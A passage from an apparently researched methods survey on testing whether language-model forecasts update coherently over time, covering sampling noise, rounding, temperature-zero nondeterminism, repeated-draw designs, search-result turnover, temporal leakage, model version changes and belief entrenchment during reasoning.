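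Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) took a larger sample in *CFOs Meet LLMs*. They asked GPT-5.4 to play the finance chief of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They sent each of 6,075 prompts three times, and the standard deviation of the three answers averaged 2.22 points across prompts. The answers were ratings, not probabilities of events, and many of the prompts listed the executive's earlier answers and the model's own earlier forecasts, which probably made the replies more similar.

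Graham and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single call at 0.958, meaning that 95.8% of the variance came from differences between prompts and the rest from differences between calls. The share from differences between calls is $s^2/\operatorname{Var}(x_t)$, which is the size of the slope bias. Even at this reliability, noise alone would produce a slope of −0.042 if these were forecasts in a drift test. The mean of three calls had a reliability of 0.985, so its slope would be −0.015.

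A tester should average variances rather than standard deviations, as the same figures show. Squaring the average standard deviation of 2.22 gives a variance of about 5, but a reliability of 0.958 implies a variance of about 11. Some prompts probably produced much more scattered answers than others, which would raise the average variance more than the average standard deviation. Standard deviations estimated from only three calls also tend to be too low. The 0.04 for AuditForecast is an average of standard deviations too, so the 0.19 over sixty days may be an underestimate.

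### Rounding to familiar numbers

Models also give some numbers more often than others. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, and mostly on multiples of five. Unlike random noise, rounding depends on the forecast. A forecast that falls gradually from 26% to 14% over fifteen quiet days has a movement of about 0.001. Rounded to multiples of five, it drops from 25% to 20% and then to 15%, for a movement of 0.005. Small ups and downs within one rounding interval disappear.

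In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, rounding had a small and erratic effect. Rounding to the nearest 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% gave ratios of 0.998, 0.999, 1.001 and 1.094. With 5% rounding and signals of varying reliability, the ratio ranged from 0.986 to 1.050. Because rounding can raise or lower the ratio, no single correction would work, and testers do better to prevent rounding than to adjust for it.

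Random variation can help recover a model's underlying forecast when its answers are rounded. If the underlying forecast is 33% and the model answers 30% on two calls in five and 35% on the other three, the average over many calls is 33%. If it answers 35% every time, the average stays at 35%.

Testers can also change how they ask. One of the prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes the instruction not to "unnecessarily favour round numbers". Jhang asked for five candidate probabilities with weights and took the weighted average. Answers at the very ends of the scale became 6.5 to 39 percentage points less common in all 15 model set-ups. But in most set-ups the forecasts also responded less to new information, so this method can replace one distortion with another.

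### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

A model writes its answer one token, or fragment of text, at a time. The temperature setting controls how random each choice is, and at zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. Even at zero, identical prompts often give different answers, although in principle the answers should be the same.

The variation arises because computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how these tiny differences can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. After that the text is different, and if the model writes several pages of reasoning before it states a probability, the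 probability may be different too. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it controls only the random choice of tokens, not which other requests share the batch.

The effect on scores can be small. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a test of 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero with GPT-4o-mini, and the best and worst runs differed by 13 correct answers. (More than 13 individual answers may have changed, since gains and losses offset each other in the total.)

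Full repeatability is possible, but it slows the system. The company Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from 1,000 runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by making the arithmetic independent of the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that a later version by another team cut the loss to about 34%.

Making the model perfectly repeatable would not solve the problem in a test over time, because the prompt changes on every date. Suppose that Monday's prompt makes the model 51% likely to answer 30% and 49% likely to answer 40%. On Tuesday a trivial article reverses these chances. The average answer rises only from 34.9% to 35.1%, but at temperature zero the model gives its more likely answer, which is 30% on Monday and 40% on Tuesday. Repeating either prompt would show no variation, so the tester would estimate the noise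 as zero and mistake the ten-point jump for a reaction to news. Sampling at the normal temperature gives a better picture of the underlying forecast.

Some testers avoid sampling by using the probability the model gives to the token "yes" as the forecast. This removes the random choice of words, but the probability itself can still vary because of differences in arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes and found that they varied negligibly near 0 and 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise also distorts coherence tests most in that range.

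### A design with repeated draws

A tester can measure the noise directly by asking more than once on each date.

1. Save the complete prompt for each date, including the documents that the search returned, and send it to the model at least twice in separate stateless calls. Running the whole system again answers a broader question, because each run may find different documents.
2. Estimate the noise. Half the squared difference between two answers to the same prompt is an unbiased estimate of $s^2$. It is very rough for one prompt but accurate when averaged over several hundred.
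3. For the regression, use one answer, $x_t^A$, as the earlier forecast and another, $x_t^B$, as the starting point of the revision. Their errors are independent, so noise no longer creates a slope. Dividing the covariance of $x_{t+1}-x_t^B$ and $x_t^A$ by the covariance of the two answers, instead of by the variance of one of them, also stops noise from shrinking a genuine slope.
4. For the correlation of successive revisions, end the first revision with one of the middle date's answers and begin the second with the other.
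5. For movement, subtract $2s^2$ per step. Alternatively, calculate each step's excess movement as $(2x_t^A-1)(x_t^B-x_{t+1})$. This is the one-step formula for movement minus uncertainty reduction with separate answers in its two factors, and its expected value is zero for a coherent forecaster whatever the amount of noise.
6. If there are more than two answers per date, average them within each role. The average of $K$ answers has a noise variance of $s^2/K$, so five answers per date reduce the extra movement over sixty days from 0.19 to about 0.04. Subtract what remains.
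7. Compute standard errors by question, or by group of related questions. Five answers to one question are five measurements of the same thing. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists treating such answers as independent observations among the common errors in research on language models.

The design requires the noise on different dates to be independent. Memory can break this condition, because a forecast that is high by chance may be saved in the notes and raise the next one. All the draws for one date should therefore receive the same saved notes. Memory can also change the size of the revisions.

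Repeated draws cost money, but a tester can keep the number of calls the same by asking on fewer dates. When the standard deviation between draws is 0.04, sixty single daily calls give 0.19 of extra movement, while five draws on every fifth day, also sixty calls, give less than 0.01. Asking less often gives less detail about when the forecast changed, which matters if the aim is to catch an overreaction that lasts only a day or two. Repeated draws matter most where genuine revisions are tiny, as on questions that resolve decades from now.

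### Correcting for noise with earlier dates

Some data contain only one answer per date. If a regression's predictor contains measurement error, statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* applies a standard remedy for it. In that study, language models chose batches of experiments over ten rounds. A second model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave each option of being in the best combination, so the measured beliefs also contained the second model's reading errors.

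The remedy uses the belief from one date further back:

$$\tilde M = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_{t+1}-x_t,\; x_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Cov}(x_t,\; x_{t-1})} .$$

The revision contains the noise from dates $t$ and $t+1$, while $x_{t-1}$ contains only the noise from date $t-1$, so noise contributes nothing to the numerator. Noise also contributes nothing to the denominator. For a coherent forecaster, the numerator is zero. The earlier date serves the same purpose as the second draw in the repeated-draw design.

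For movement, the study estimates the noise from the forecast path. The expected product of two successive revisions is $-s^2$ for a coherent forecaster, so the study multiplies the average product by −2 to estimate $2s^2$, the amount to subtract. If the estimate is negative, it subtracts nothing.

The researchers checked both corrections on 300 simulated runs of an agent that updated exactly by Bayes' rule, with noise added to its beliefs to match the level in their real data. Although the agent was coherent, its slope was −0.035 and its excess movement was 0.024 before correction. The corrected values were 0.002 and −0.001, and neither differed from zero by more than chance would explain. Both corrections also worked in a version with many beliefs close to 0 or 1. The researchers credit Claude Opus 4.8 with noticing the bias during a search for bugs, although the fix it proposed did not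 completely remove the bias. The five models in the study still overreacted after the correction.

The corrections have weaknesses that a simulated coherent agent can't reveal. The first pair of dates drops out of the regression because there is no earlier belief to use. The method also assumes that errors don't carry over from one date to the next. If the second model consistently overestimated the confidence expressed in a particular style of writing, the same error would appear on neighbouring dates and affect the earlier belief too.

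More seriously, the movement correction treats every reversal as noise. A forecaster who overreacts to news on Monday and returns to a sensible number on Tuesday also produces a negative product of successive revisions, so the correction subtracts part of the overreaction. A forecaster who takes in news too slowly has positively correlated revisions, which offset the effect of the noise and make the estimate of $s^2$ too small. Repeated draws on the same evidence avoid both errors, because news can't make two answers from the same date differ.

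### One answer or the average

There is a good case for leaving the noise in, because a person who asks a model for a forecast normally asks once and gets one noisy answer. Augenblick and Rabin make a similar point about people, suggesting that large fluctuations may be better treated as a failure to update rationally if they are random changes in what someone believes rather than errors in reporting it. This argument is arguably stronger for a language model, which keeps no settled belief between stateless calls. The underlying forecast is an average that a tester calculates and an ordinary user never sees.

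The noise adds little to the average error of the forecasts, but it is a bigger problem for someone who watches them for changes. Noise with standard deviation $s$ adds $s^2$ to the expected Brier score, or only 0.0016 when $s$ is 0.04. AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 scored 0.1225 on Polymarket questions, so noise of this size would account for little more than 1% of its score. But if the noise follows a bell curve and the user compares one answer a day with the previous day's, an alert for changes of five percentage points or more would go off on about 38% of days without news. With the average of five answers each day, it would go off on about 5% of them.

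Decisions based on a threshold can also flip between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed identical simulated data three times and reached a yes/no conclusion each time. For the three strongest models, two runs on the same data disagreed 12%, 15% and 20% of the time. Different evidence can't explain this, but when the evidence is borderline, a small difference between runs can reverse a yes/no conclusion.

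One reason to remove noise is to test whether the model gives news the right weight. Suppose one model updates perfectly except for random variation between calls, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and another has no noise but overreacts to every article. Both could have a ratio of 1.8 over sixty days, so a single ratio computed from single answers can't distinguish them. Asking each model many times and averaging the answers would remove the first model's noise but not the second's overreaction.

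Lin advises matching the evidence to the claim by averaging repeated answers if the average is the object of study and otherwise analysing them as related observations. A forecasting test should average as many answers as go into each forecast that users receive. Murphy's system averages five runs by default, so the test should use the five-run average, since single runs would make the system look more erratic than it is. But when each run does its own searches, averaging adds information as well as reducing noise, because the average draws on more documents than any one run read. The average's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the model uses a fixed set of documents.

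A test of a system that gives single answers should report the ratio twice, once from single answers and once with the noise removed. If the first is 1.8 and the second is 1.0, users can fix the problem by asking several times. If both are 1.8, more calls won't help, because the problem comes from how the model updates, its first forecasts, or the evidence it received.

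## Changing search results, training cutoffs and model versions

Averaging repeated answers reduces sampling noise, but a model that updates well can still fail a coherence test if its inputs change in the wrong way. The search tool may return different documents on each date, and some of them may reveal later events. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or its provider may change it during the test. These problems can make a model appear to overreact when it doesn't, or hide a real overreaction.

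### When today's search misses yesterday's evidence

The martingale property requires each day's information to include the previous day's, and a fresh search on each date doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the event is that two fair coins, A and B, both land heads. On day one the search finds only a report on coin A. On day two it finds only a report on coin B, and the model has no memory of the first report.

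The four possible results are equally likely. On each day the right forecast is 50% after a report of heads and 0% after a report of tails. Both days' forecasts are calibrated, because the event happens half the time after a forecast of 50% and never after a forecast of 0%.

| Coin A | Coin B | Day one | Day two | Squared revision | Day two with both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
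| heads | tails | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| tails | tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected movement is 0.125, but the uncertainty reduction is zero because the average uncertainty is 0.125 on both days. The revisions are also predictable. Forecasts of 50% fall to an average of 25% and forecasts of 0% rise to an average of 25%, so the slope of the revision on the first forecast is −1. The model sometimes moves from exactly 0% to 50%, the one change that Molavi's results rule out for any Bayesian. Yet on each day the model made the best possible forecast from the evidence it had.

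If the second search returns both reports, the last column of the table applies. Expected movement is still 0.125, but no uncertainty remains on day two, so the uncertainty reduction is also 0.125 and the model passes the test exactly. More generally, if the second search finds the report on coin A again with probability $r$, the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction is $1/r$ and the slope is $-(1-r)$. For example, a search that loses the earlier report one time in five gives a ratio of 1.25 and a slope of −0.2, which a tester would probably blame on the model overreacting.

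### What four search tools returned

Tao and colleagues measured how much search results changed while forecasting questions were still open. In September 2026 they chose 150 yes/no questions from Polymarket and Kalshi that would close within 14 days. They queried four commercial search tools every two days until the event began or the question closed. Serper returns Google's results, Exa searches its own index by meaning, and Tavily and Parallel select text for language models.

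A language model wrote up to four shared queries for each question and date. They covered the source that would settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not happen. The model could add two more queries for a tool whose results left a gap. The software stored every result with its query and retrieval time, and it marked a late collection as missed instead of filling it in later. This produced 614 sets of evidence, one for each question and date, with about 131,000 search results in total.

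On a question's second date, 71% of the web addresses that the four tools returned were new, and on every later date more than 40% were. The tools together returned about 133 different addresses per question on a typical date and 374 over the question's life, so searching on a single date typically missed most of them.

Turnover doesn't measure lost information directly, because a new page may repeat an old story. In the main runs, where the models kept notes between dates, the size of their revisions correlated only 0.02 with the arrival of new addresses, compared with 0.26 for the size of the market's moves. The coin example applies only to the extent that a missing page held information the remaining pages lack.

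The four search tools also found mostly different pages, and four in five addresses appeared in only one tool's results. Gemini 3.8 Flash's last forecasts before each event had a Brier score of 0.212 with Parallel's evidence, 0.213 with Exa's, 0.218 with Tavily's and 0.255 with Serper's. The gap of 0.043 between the best and worst tools is larger than the 0.027 between the best and worst of four models that read the same Tavily results, although nearly all of that gap is due to Serper. Switching search tools during a test may therefore change the forecasts as much as switching models, and the change affects every question on the same date.

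### Later information in search results

A search made while a question is open can return only what was public at the time. A new search for an old question can also return pages published later. Testers usually ask the search engine for pages from before the forecast date, but Tao and colleagues found a publication date on only 36.8% of their documents. Of those, 6.7% were dated later than the day the software retrieved them. These were typically previews of games that carried the date of the upcoming event, and the site later replaces their text with the result.

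To test the date filters, they waited until 60 of the questions had settled and repeated two of the original queries for each. They set the filters to exclude anything published after the last recorded date. A language model given the outcome then judged whether the results revealed it.

| Evidence | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score of Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | 0.224 |
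| Serper, searched afterwards with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for live results consists mostly of facts that were already public and false alarms by the judge. Exa's filter removed every page with a late date but kept undated pages, which made up 61% of its results.

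El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They searched for evidence on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with date filters set to the day each question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some sites had updated old pages, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Other pages had the wrong date or new headlines in the sidebar. Omissions could also reveal an answer. For example, a timeline of US–Iran relations up to 2025 that mentions no war shows that none happened by 2024.

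On 93 of the questions with a page that revealed the answer, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 when it read only clean pages and improved to 0.108 when it read only strongly leaking pages. It read the leaking pages without the 70 or so harmless pages that would normally accompany them, so the gain may be smaller in an ordinary test.

A page's search rank can leak later information even if its text does not. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and found an article on the Electoral College near the top. Google's current ranking links that date with US politics because of the events of January 2021.

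Another approach is to have a language model check each page before the forecaster reads it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 61 resolved questions, and the scores of five models fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Some of that drop may have come from removing too much, because the checker had the answer and could reject an early article for predicting it correctly. Rejecting such articles keeps forecasts from moving towards the outcome as soon as they should. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) avoided this problem by giving its checker neither the question nor the answer. That checker withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages.

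A page that reveals the outcome creates false movement if the search returns it on some dates but not others. Suppose the event will happen, the forecast without the page stays at 50%, and the search returns the page on a random half of the dates. The forecast then jumps between 50% and 100%, for an average movement of 0.125 per step without any news.

### How steady leakage hides movement

Leakage that is present on every date has the opposite effect, whether it comes from search or training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a point between the honest forecast and the outcome:

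$$x_t = (1-w)\,p_t + w\,Y .$$

Here $w$ is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for full knowledge of the answer. The formula is simplified and does not cover leaked information that misleads the model.

Suppose honest forecasts start at 50% and move to 80% or 20%, and $w$ is 0.5. If the event will happen, the leaked forecasts start at 75% and move to 90% or 60%. Movement falls from 0.09 to 0.0225, while uncertainty reduction falls only from 0.09 to 0.0675, so the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction drops from 1 to one third.

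In general, the pull multiplies every revision by $1-w$ and movement by $(1-w)^2$. If the honest forecasts are calibrated on each date, it multiplies average uncertainty, and therefore uncertainty reduction, by $1-w^2$. The ratio changes by a factor of

$$\frac{(1-w)^2}{1-w^2} = \frac{1-w}{1+w} .$$

A 9% pull is enough to lower a ratio of 1.20, the figure for Augenblick and Rabin's volunteers, to 1. Leakage can therefore cancel real excess volatility and make a forecaster that updates badly look coherent.

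It also creates a positive slope. In the example, the average forecast rises from 75% to 84% if the event will happen and falls from 25% to 16% if it won't. A forecaster that updates too slowly on news would produce the same pattern. The effect on accuracy is even larger. Zhang and Stadie show that a half-strength pull cuts the Brier score by three quarters.

A model that recalls the outcome and answers 100% or 0% on every date is harder to detect because a constant forecast passes every test while the question is open. If a model's knowledge cutoff falls in the middle of the replayed period, its forecasts may stay flat until the cutoff, because the first one already reflects the news up to then, and move normally afterwards. These forecasts are also coherent, because the model starts with more information and loses none of it. The test result is correct but doesn't show how the model would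 have handled the early news.

Choosing questions after they have resolved can also leak outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 in a set limited to questions that had already resolved. Such a question can resolve before 2036 only if the answer is yes. A model that infers this will start with a forecast near the answer, while the forecasts of a model that doesn't will drift upward on average.

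### How far to trust a cutoff date

The simplest protection against leakage is to use only questions whose first forecast date falls after the model's knowledge cutoff. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule separately to each model and question. It also applies a date filter and checks each search result. An audit found leakage in 1.37% of the results that remained.

However, the published cutoff may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues describe it as a guideline for users, not a guarantee. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, though it might have guessed from earlier reports of a planned visit. They recommend adding a buffer of a few months to the stated cutoff or using the model's release date, which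 is a firm upper limit if the developer makes no later changes.

Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff is a poor way to check whether it has seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have seen the answers. Four still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 on a measure of Brier improvement over human forecasts, probably because their background knowledge was more current for those questions. Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another whose training ended before all the questions.

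Equal scores on older and newer questions don't prove that a model is free of leakage either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without search on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The four Claude models showed no sign of an advantage on older events, scoring 0.196 to 0.220 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.183 to 0.192 on those that resolved after June 2025. But according to the cutoffs listed in the study, three of the four had training data from after June 2025. A model without leakage might also have done worse on the older questions, which would hide some leakage.

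### Does "today is T" make a model forget?

Stating a date in the prompt tells the model how much time remains, but it doesn't erase what the model learned about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then compared questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs with questions that resolved after them. Early human forecasts scored similarly on the two groups (0.232 and 0.243), so the models should have too if the instruction had worked. It closed only 48% of the gap in the models' scores, with 91% closed on business questions but 33% on geopolitics, where heavy news coverage may make outcomes harder to ignore.

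The strongest evidence that this gap comes from memory is its timing. GPT-5.1's error jumped in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's in January 2025, each at about the model's training cutoff. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although their scores on later questions were similar.

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of explanations didn't mention later events, yet these models had larger gaps than the others. Checks that examine a model's claims one at a time, such as the method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), can find and remove stated facts from after the cutoff, but they can't detect a memory that changes the probability without appearing in the text.

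In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction "Assume today is May 1, 2009" leaves more leakage than "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". Leakage was also lower when the instruction came before the question rather than after it. They then measured how often models gave the true outcome when the stated date was shortly before the event.

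| Model | 30 days before | 14 days before | 1 day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 11% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 42% | 44% |

The measure counts every correct answer as a leak, so some of the leaks it counts from the day before may have been good guesses. If most were real leaks, a replayed path from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would move quickly towards the outcome in the last days even without new articles, which would look like good use of late news. The wording matters much less for events after the cutoff, because the model has no knowledge of the outcome to ignore.

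### When the model itself changes

Live tests avoid leaked outcomes but take weeks or months, during which the provider may change the model. Suppose a new version's forecasts are three points lower on average. In a test of 200 questions whose revisions typically vary by ten points, the standard error of the average revision is about 0.7 points if the questions are independent. But the model change affects all 200 questions at once, so their revisions that day are not independent. Treating them as independent would put the drop more than four standard errors from zero and greatly overstate the evidence of drift. If the new version's forecasts are also less extreme, high forecasts fall and low ones rise that day, which gives a negative slope between earlier forecasts and their revisions.

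Changes to the models that providers serve are fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 likely changes. Their check sends the single letter "x" and compares the probabilities of the reply's first token with earlier ones. It can detect a single step of further training and costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. It works only if the provider reveals token probabilities, which 23% of the services on one large marketplace did. A detected change may have no noticeable effect on forecasts.

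Using a fixed model name only partly protects a test from changes between runs. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a full model name always refers to the same weights, while some shorter names for older models point to the latest snapshot. But the software around the weights can still change. Willison (2025), in *9th September 2025*, quotes a notice from Anthropic about a bug that lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers for a month, during which the name of the weights stayed the same.

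### Controls

As a first control, testers should freeze the exact model version and everything else that isn't supposed to change. They should also record any known service faults and check whether a large part of the average revision falls on one date. Freezing works only until the provider withdraws the model, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of withdrawal. A tester using an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping a copy of the model and the software that runs it.

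The second control is an accumulating corpus, where the tester adds documents but never removes them. Wang and colleagues built a dated archive of about 20 million news pages and ranked results using only documents from before the forecast date, so the same query always returns the same results for that date. But the model can still lose evidence as the archive grows, because the search returns only the top few documents and a new article can push an old one off the list. So the tester also has to save every document the model has received and include it in all later prompts. In ForecastGym, rereading all earlier evidence took about twice as many input tokens as keeping notes.

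The third control is to rerun yesterday's exact prompt today, including yesterday's evidence. Any difference between the two answers can't come from the news, because the prompt hasn't changed. With a few more prompts, the tester can separate the effects of the date, the new documents and the documents that are missing today. The numbers below are invented, and each answer is an average of many calls.

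| Prompt | Answer | Change from previous row | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's prompt, sent yesterday | 0.62 | | |
| Yesterday's prompt, sent today | 0.58 | −0.04 | model or service, plus remaining noise |
| Yesterday's evidence with today's date | 0.57 | −0.01 | passage of time |
| Yesterday's and today's evidence with today's date | 0.66 | +0.09 | new evidence |
| Today's evidence alone with today's date | 0.49 | −0.17 | missing earlier evidence |

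An ordinary test would record a fall from 62% to 49%. The rise from 58% to 66% is the change that matters for coherence, because both answers come from today's model and the second prompt contains all the evidence in the first. A tester can use these controlled revisions in the regression and the movement comparison. The tester can also use the original and repeated answers to yesterday's prompt as the two separate draws that remove the bias from sampling noise.

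Re-asking a question can fail to reveal that the model learned the outcome in training. That knowledge affects both answers and mostly cancels in the difference, leaving revisions that are too small. Only a question that was still open when the model's training ended rules this out.

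## Controlled experiments on reasoning and single news items

Researchers can avoid most of the problems with search and timing by controlling what information a model receives and when. Some let a model reason without any news and check whether its forecast drifts. Others give it one piece of information and compare its forecasts before and after. The results look contradictory at first, because models that reasoned without news seemed to grow more confident in their starting view, models that read single headlines seemed to update too little, and models that were given a stream of data updated too much.

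### Reasoning without news

In *Martingale Score*, He, Qiu and colleagues asked whether reasoning pushes a model further towards the view it started with, a habit they call belief entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket;
- opinions that users had posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView so that others would argue against them;
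- decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

The model either reasoned alone in steps (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself that took the opposite side. It was told to doubt its own opinion, told to argue only for the view it already held, or given no special instructions.

A judge, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read the models' reasoning and assigned a probability after every step, since the models gave none while they reasoned. He et al. then regressed the change in probability at each step on the probability before it and used the slope as the score. Entrenchment makes the slope positive.

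With chain of thought, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction. It averaged 0.103 on the Reddit opinions, 0.086 on the paper decisions and 0.037 on the forecasting questions. A slope of 0.037 means that the change after a probability of 80% is, on average, about two points higher than after a probability of 20%. This effect is small but applies at every step, so if forecasts of 50% don't drift, a forecast of 70% would reach about 79% after ten steps.

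The table averages the slopes of the six models on the forecasting questions.

| Instruction | Chain of thought | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.014 |
| Doubt your own opinion | 0.018 | −0.008 |
| Argue only for your existing view | 0.062 | −0.009 |

A third of the settings therefore used an instruction designed to cause entrenchment, which raised the overall average. In the settings without it, all twelve chain-of-thought slopes on forecasting questions were still positive, and nine were statistically significant.

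In debates about forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none differed reliably from zero. These results may be weak evidence about the models' own views, because two copies told to disagree will push a reader's probability back and forth. Debate didn't remove the positive slopes on the other two kinds of question, where 35 of 36 slopes were positive.

He and colleagues also found that settings with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For chain of thought on forecasting questions, a slope of zero went with a Brier score slightly below the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, and a slope of 0.04 went with one above it, so the forecasts were weak in both cases. The link remained in regressions that controlled for the model, the instruction, the question type and the mode of reasoning, but it did not appear in the paper decisions alone. Because the analysis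 uses the absolute value of the slope, it suggests that predictable changes of any kind accompany bad forecasts, which is a weaker claim than that entrenchment causes them.

### Other explanations for the positive slopes

Independent random errors by the judge can't explain the positive slopes, because they bias the slope downwards. But the errors may not have been independent, because the judge received the whole chain of reasoning in one prompt and filled in all the probabilities in one reply. Its rating of the first step could therefore have been influenced by the conclusion.

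Suppose the true probability is $b$ before a step and $b + \Delta$ after it, and that the reasoner is coherent, so $\Delta$ is unrelated to $b$. If the judge's first rating is pulled a fraction $w$ of the way towards the later one, it reports $b + w\Delta$ and then $b + \Delta$. The measured slope becomes

$$\frac{w(1-w)\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)}{\operatorname{Var}(b) + w^2\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)} ,$$

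which is positive although the reasoner did nothing wrong. With a pull of one fifth, a typical change of ten points per step and a variance of 0.05 in the starting probabilities, the slope is 0.032, close to the average on forecasting questions.

Nobody has shown that the judge made this mistake. Its ratings correlated with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72) and three other models (about 0.75 to 0.78). But the other raters did the same task, so they could have made the same mistake. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove the problem.

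The ratings also may not describe the beliefs of the model that wrote the reasoning, because the judge was told to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". A rational observer who knew that such reasoning usually ends up more one-sided than it begins would allow for this from the start, and its probabilities would not drift even if the writer were stubborn. The positive slopes therefore describe how the beliefs of a reader who takes the text at face value change. That matters to people who read a model's reasoning, but the model's own probability could have changed differently.

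Hedged openings could also produce a positive slope. A model often starts with background and a cautious remark before it commits to a view. The judge might read this opening as 55% when the model would have said 75% if asked immediately. The slope then reflects the order in which the model reveals its view, not a change in that view. To check this, a tester could cut the reasoning off at different points and, in separate calls, ask the model itself for a probability.

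The three negative chain-of-thought slopes are also odd, because they all came from paper decisions under the instruction to argue only for the existing view, where entrenchment should have been strongest. Perhaps the first step was already so one-sided that the probability had little room to go further.

The martingale property also applies to a model that reasons without receiving new documents, if the results of its reasoning count as information. The proof assumes that information grows. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would draw every conclusion at once, so its forecast wouldn't change as it thought, but real reasoners learn things by thinking. Someone who hasn't yet multiplied 17 by 24 might give a 50% chance that the answer is above 400, then do the multiplication and get 408. A reasoner who expects, on average, to give an event a higher probability after more thought should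 raise that probability now.

The standard is therefore reasonable for reasoning too, but breaking it is less serious than predictable drift between dates. If the model's final probability is good, drift during reasoning doesn't harm a user who sees only that probability. It is harmful when the reasoning makes the final answer too extreme, which can be detected only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

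### Repeating an answer

An older line of work avoids the judge by using the probabilities a model gives to its next words. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, using artificial data such as sequences of yes/no results and of random numbers. If a Bayesian forecaster extends such a sequence with values drawn from its own predictions, those values add no new information, so its predictions for later values should stay the same on average. The models' predictions drifted, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian in general.

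Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and computed the exact probability of each option every time. Averaged over many sequences, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the growing list of answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty, because the answers vary more when the model is less certain.

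Putting five answers from separate, ordinary calls into the prompt before the sequence started reduced the early drift. Training the model further with a penalty for drifting also reduced it, and improved the model's calibration without making it less accurate.

As Kim and colleagues point out, a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The forecaster that returns to 50% from 80% or 20% has a steady average too. But their result is a reason to be careful with the first few dates of a test in which the model sees its own earlier forecasts, since forecasts on those dates may shift only because the list of past answers is short.

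### Overreaction when data arrive

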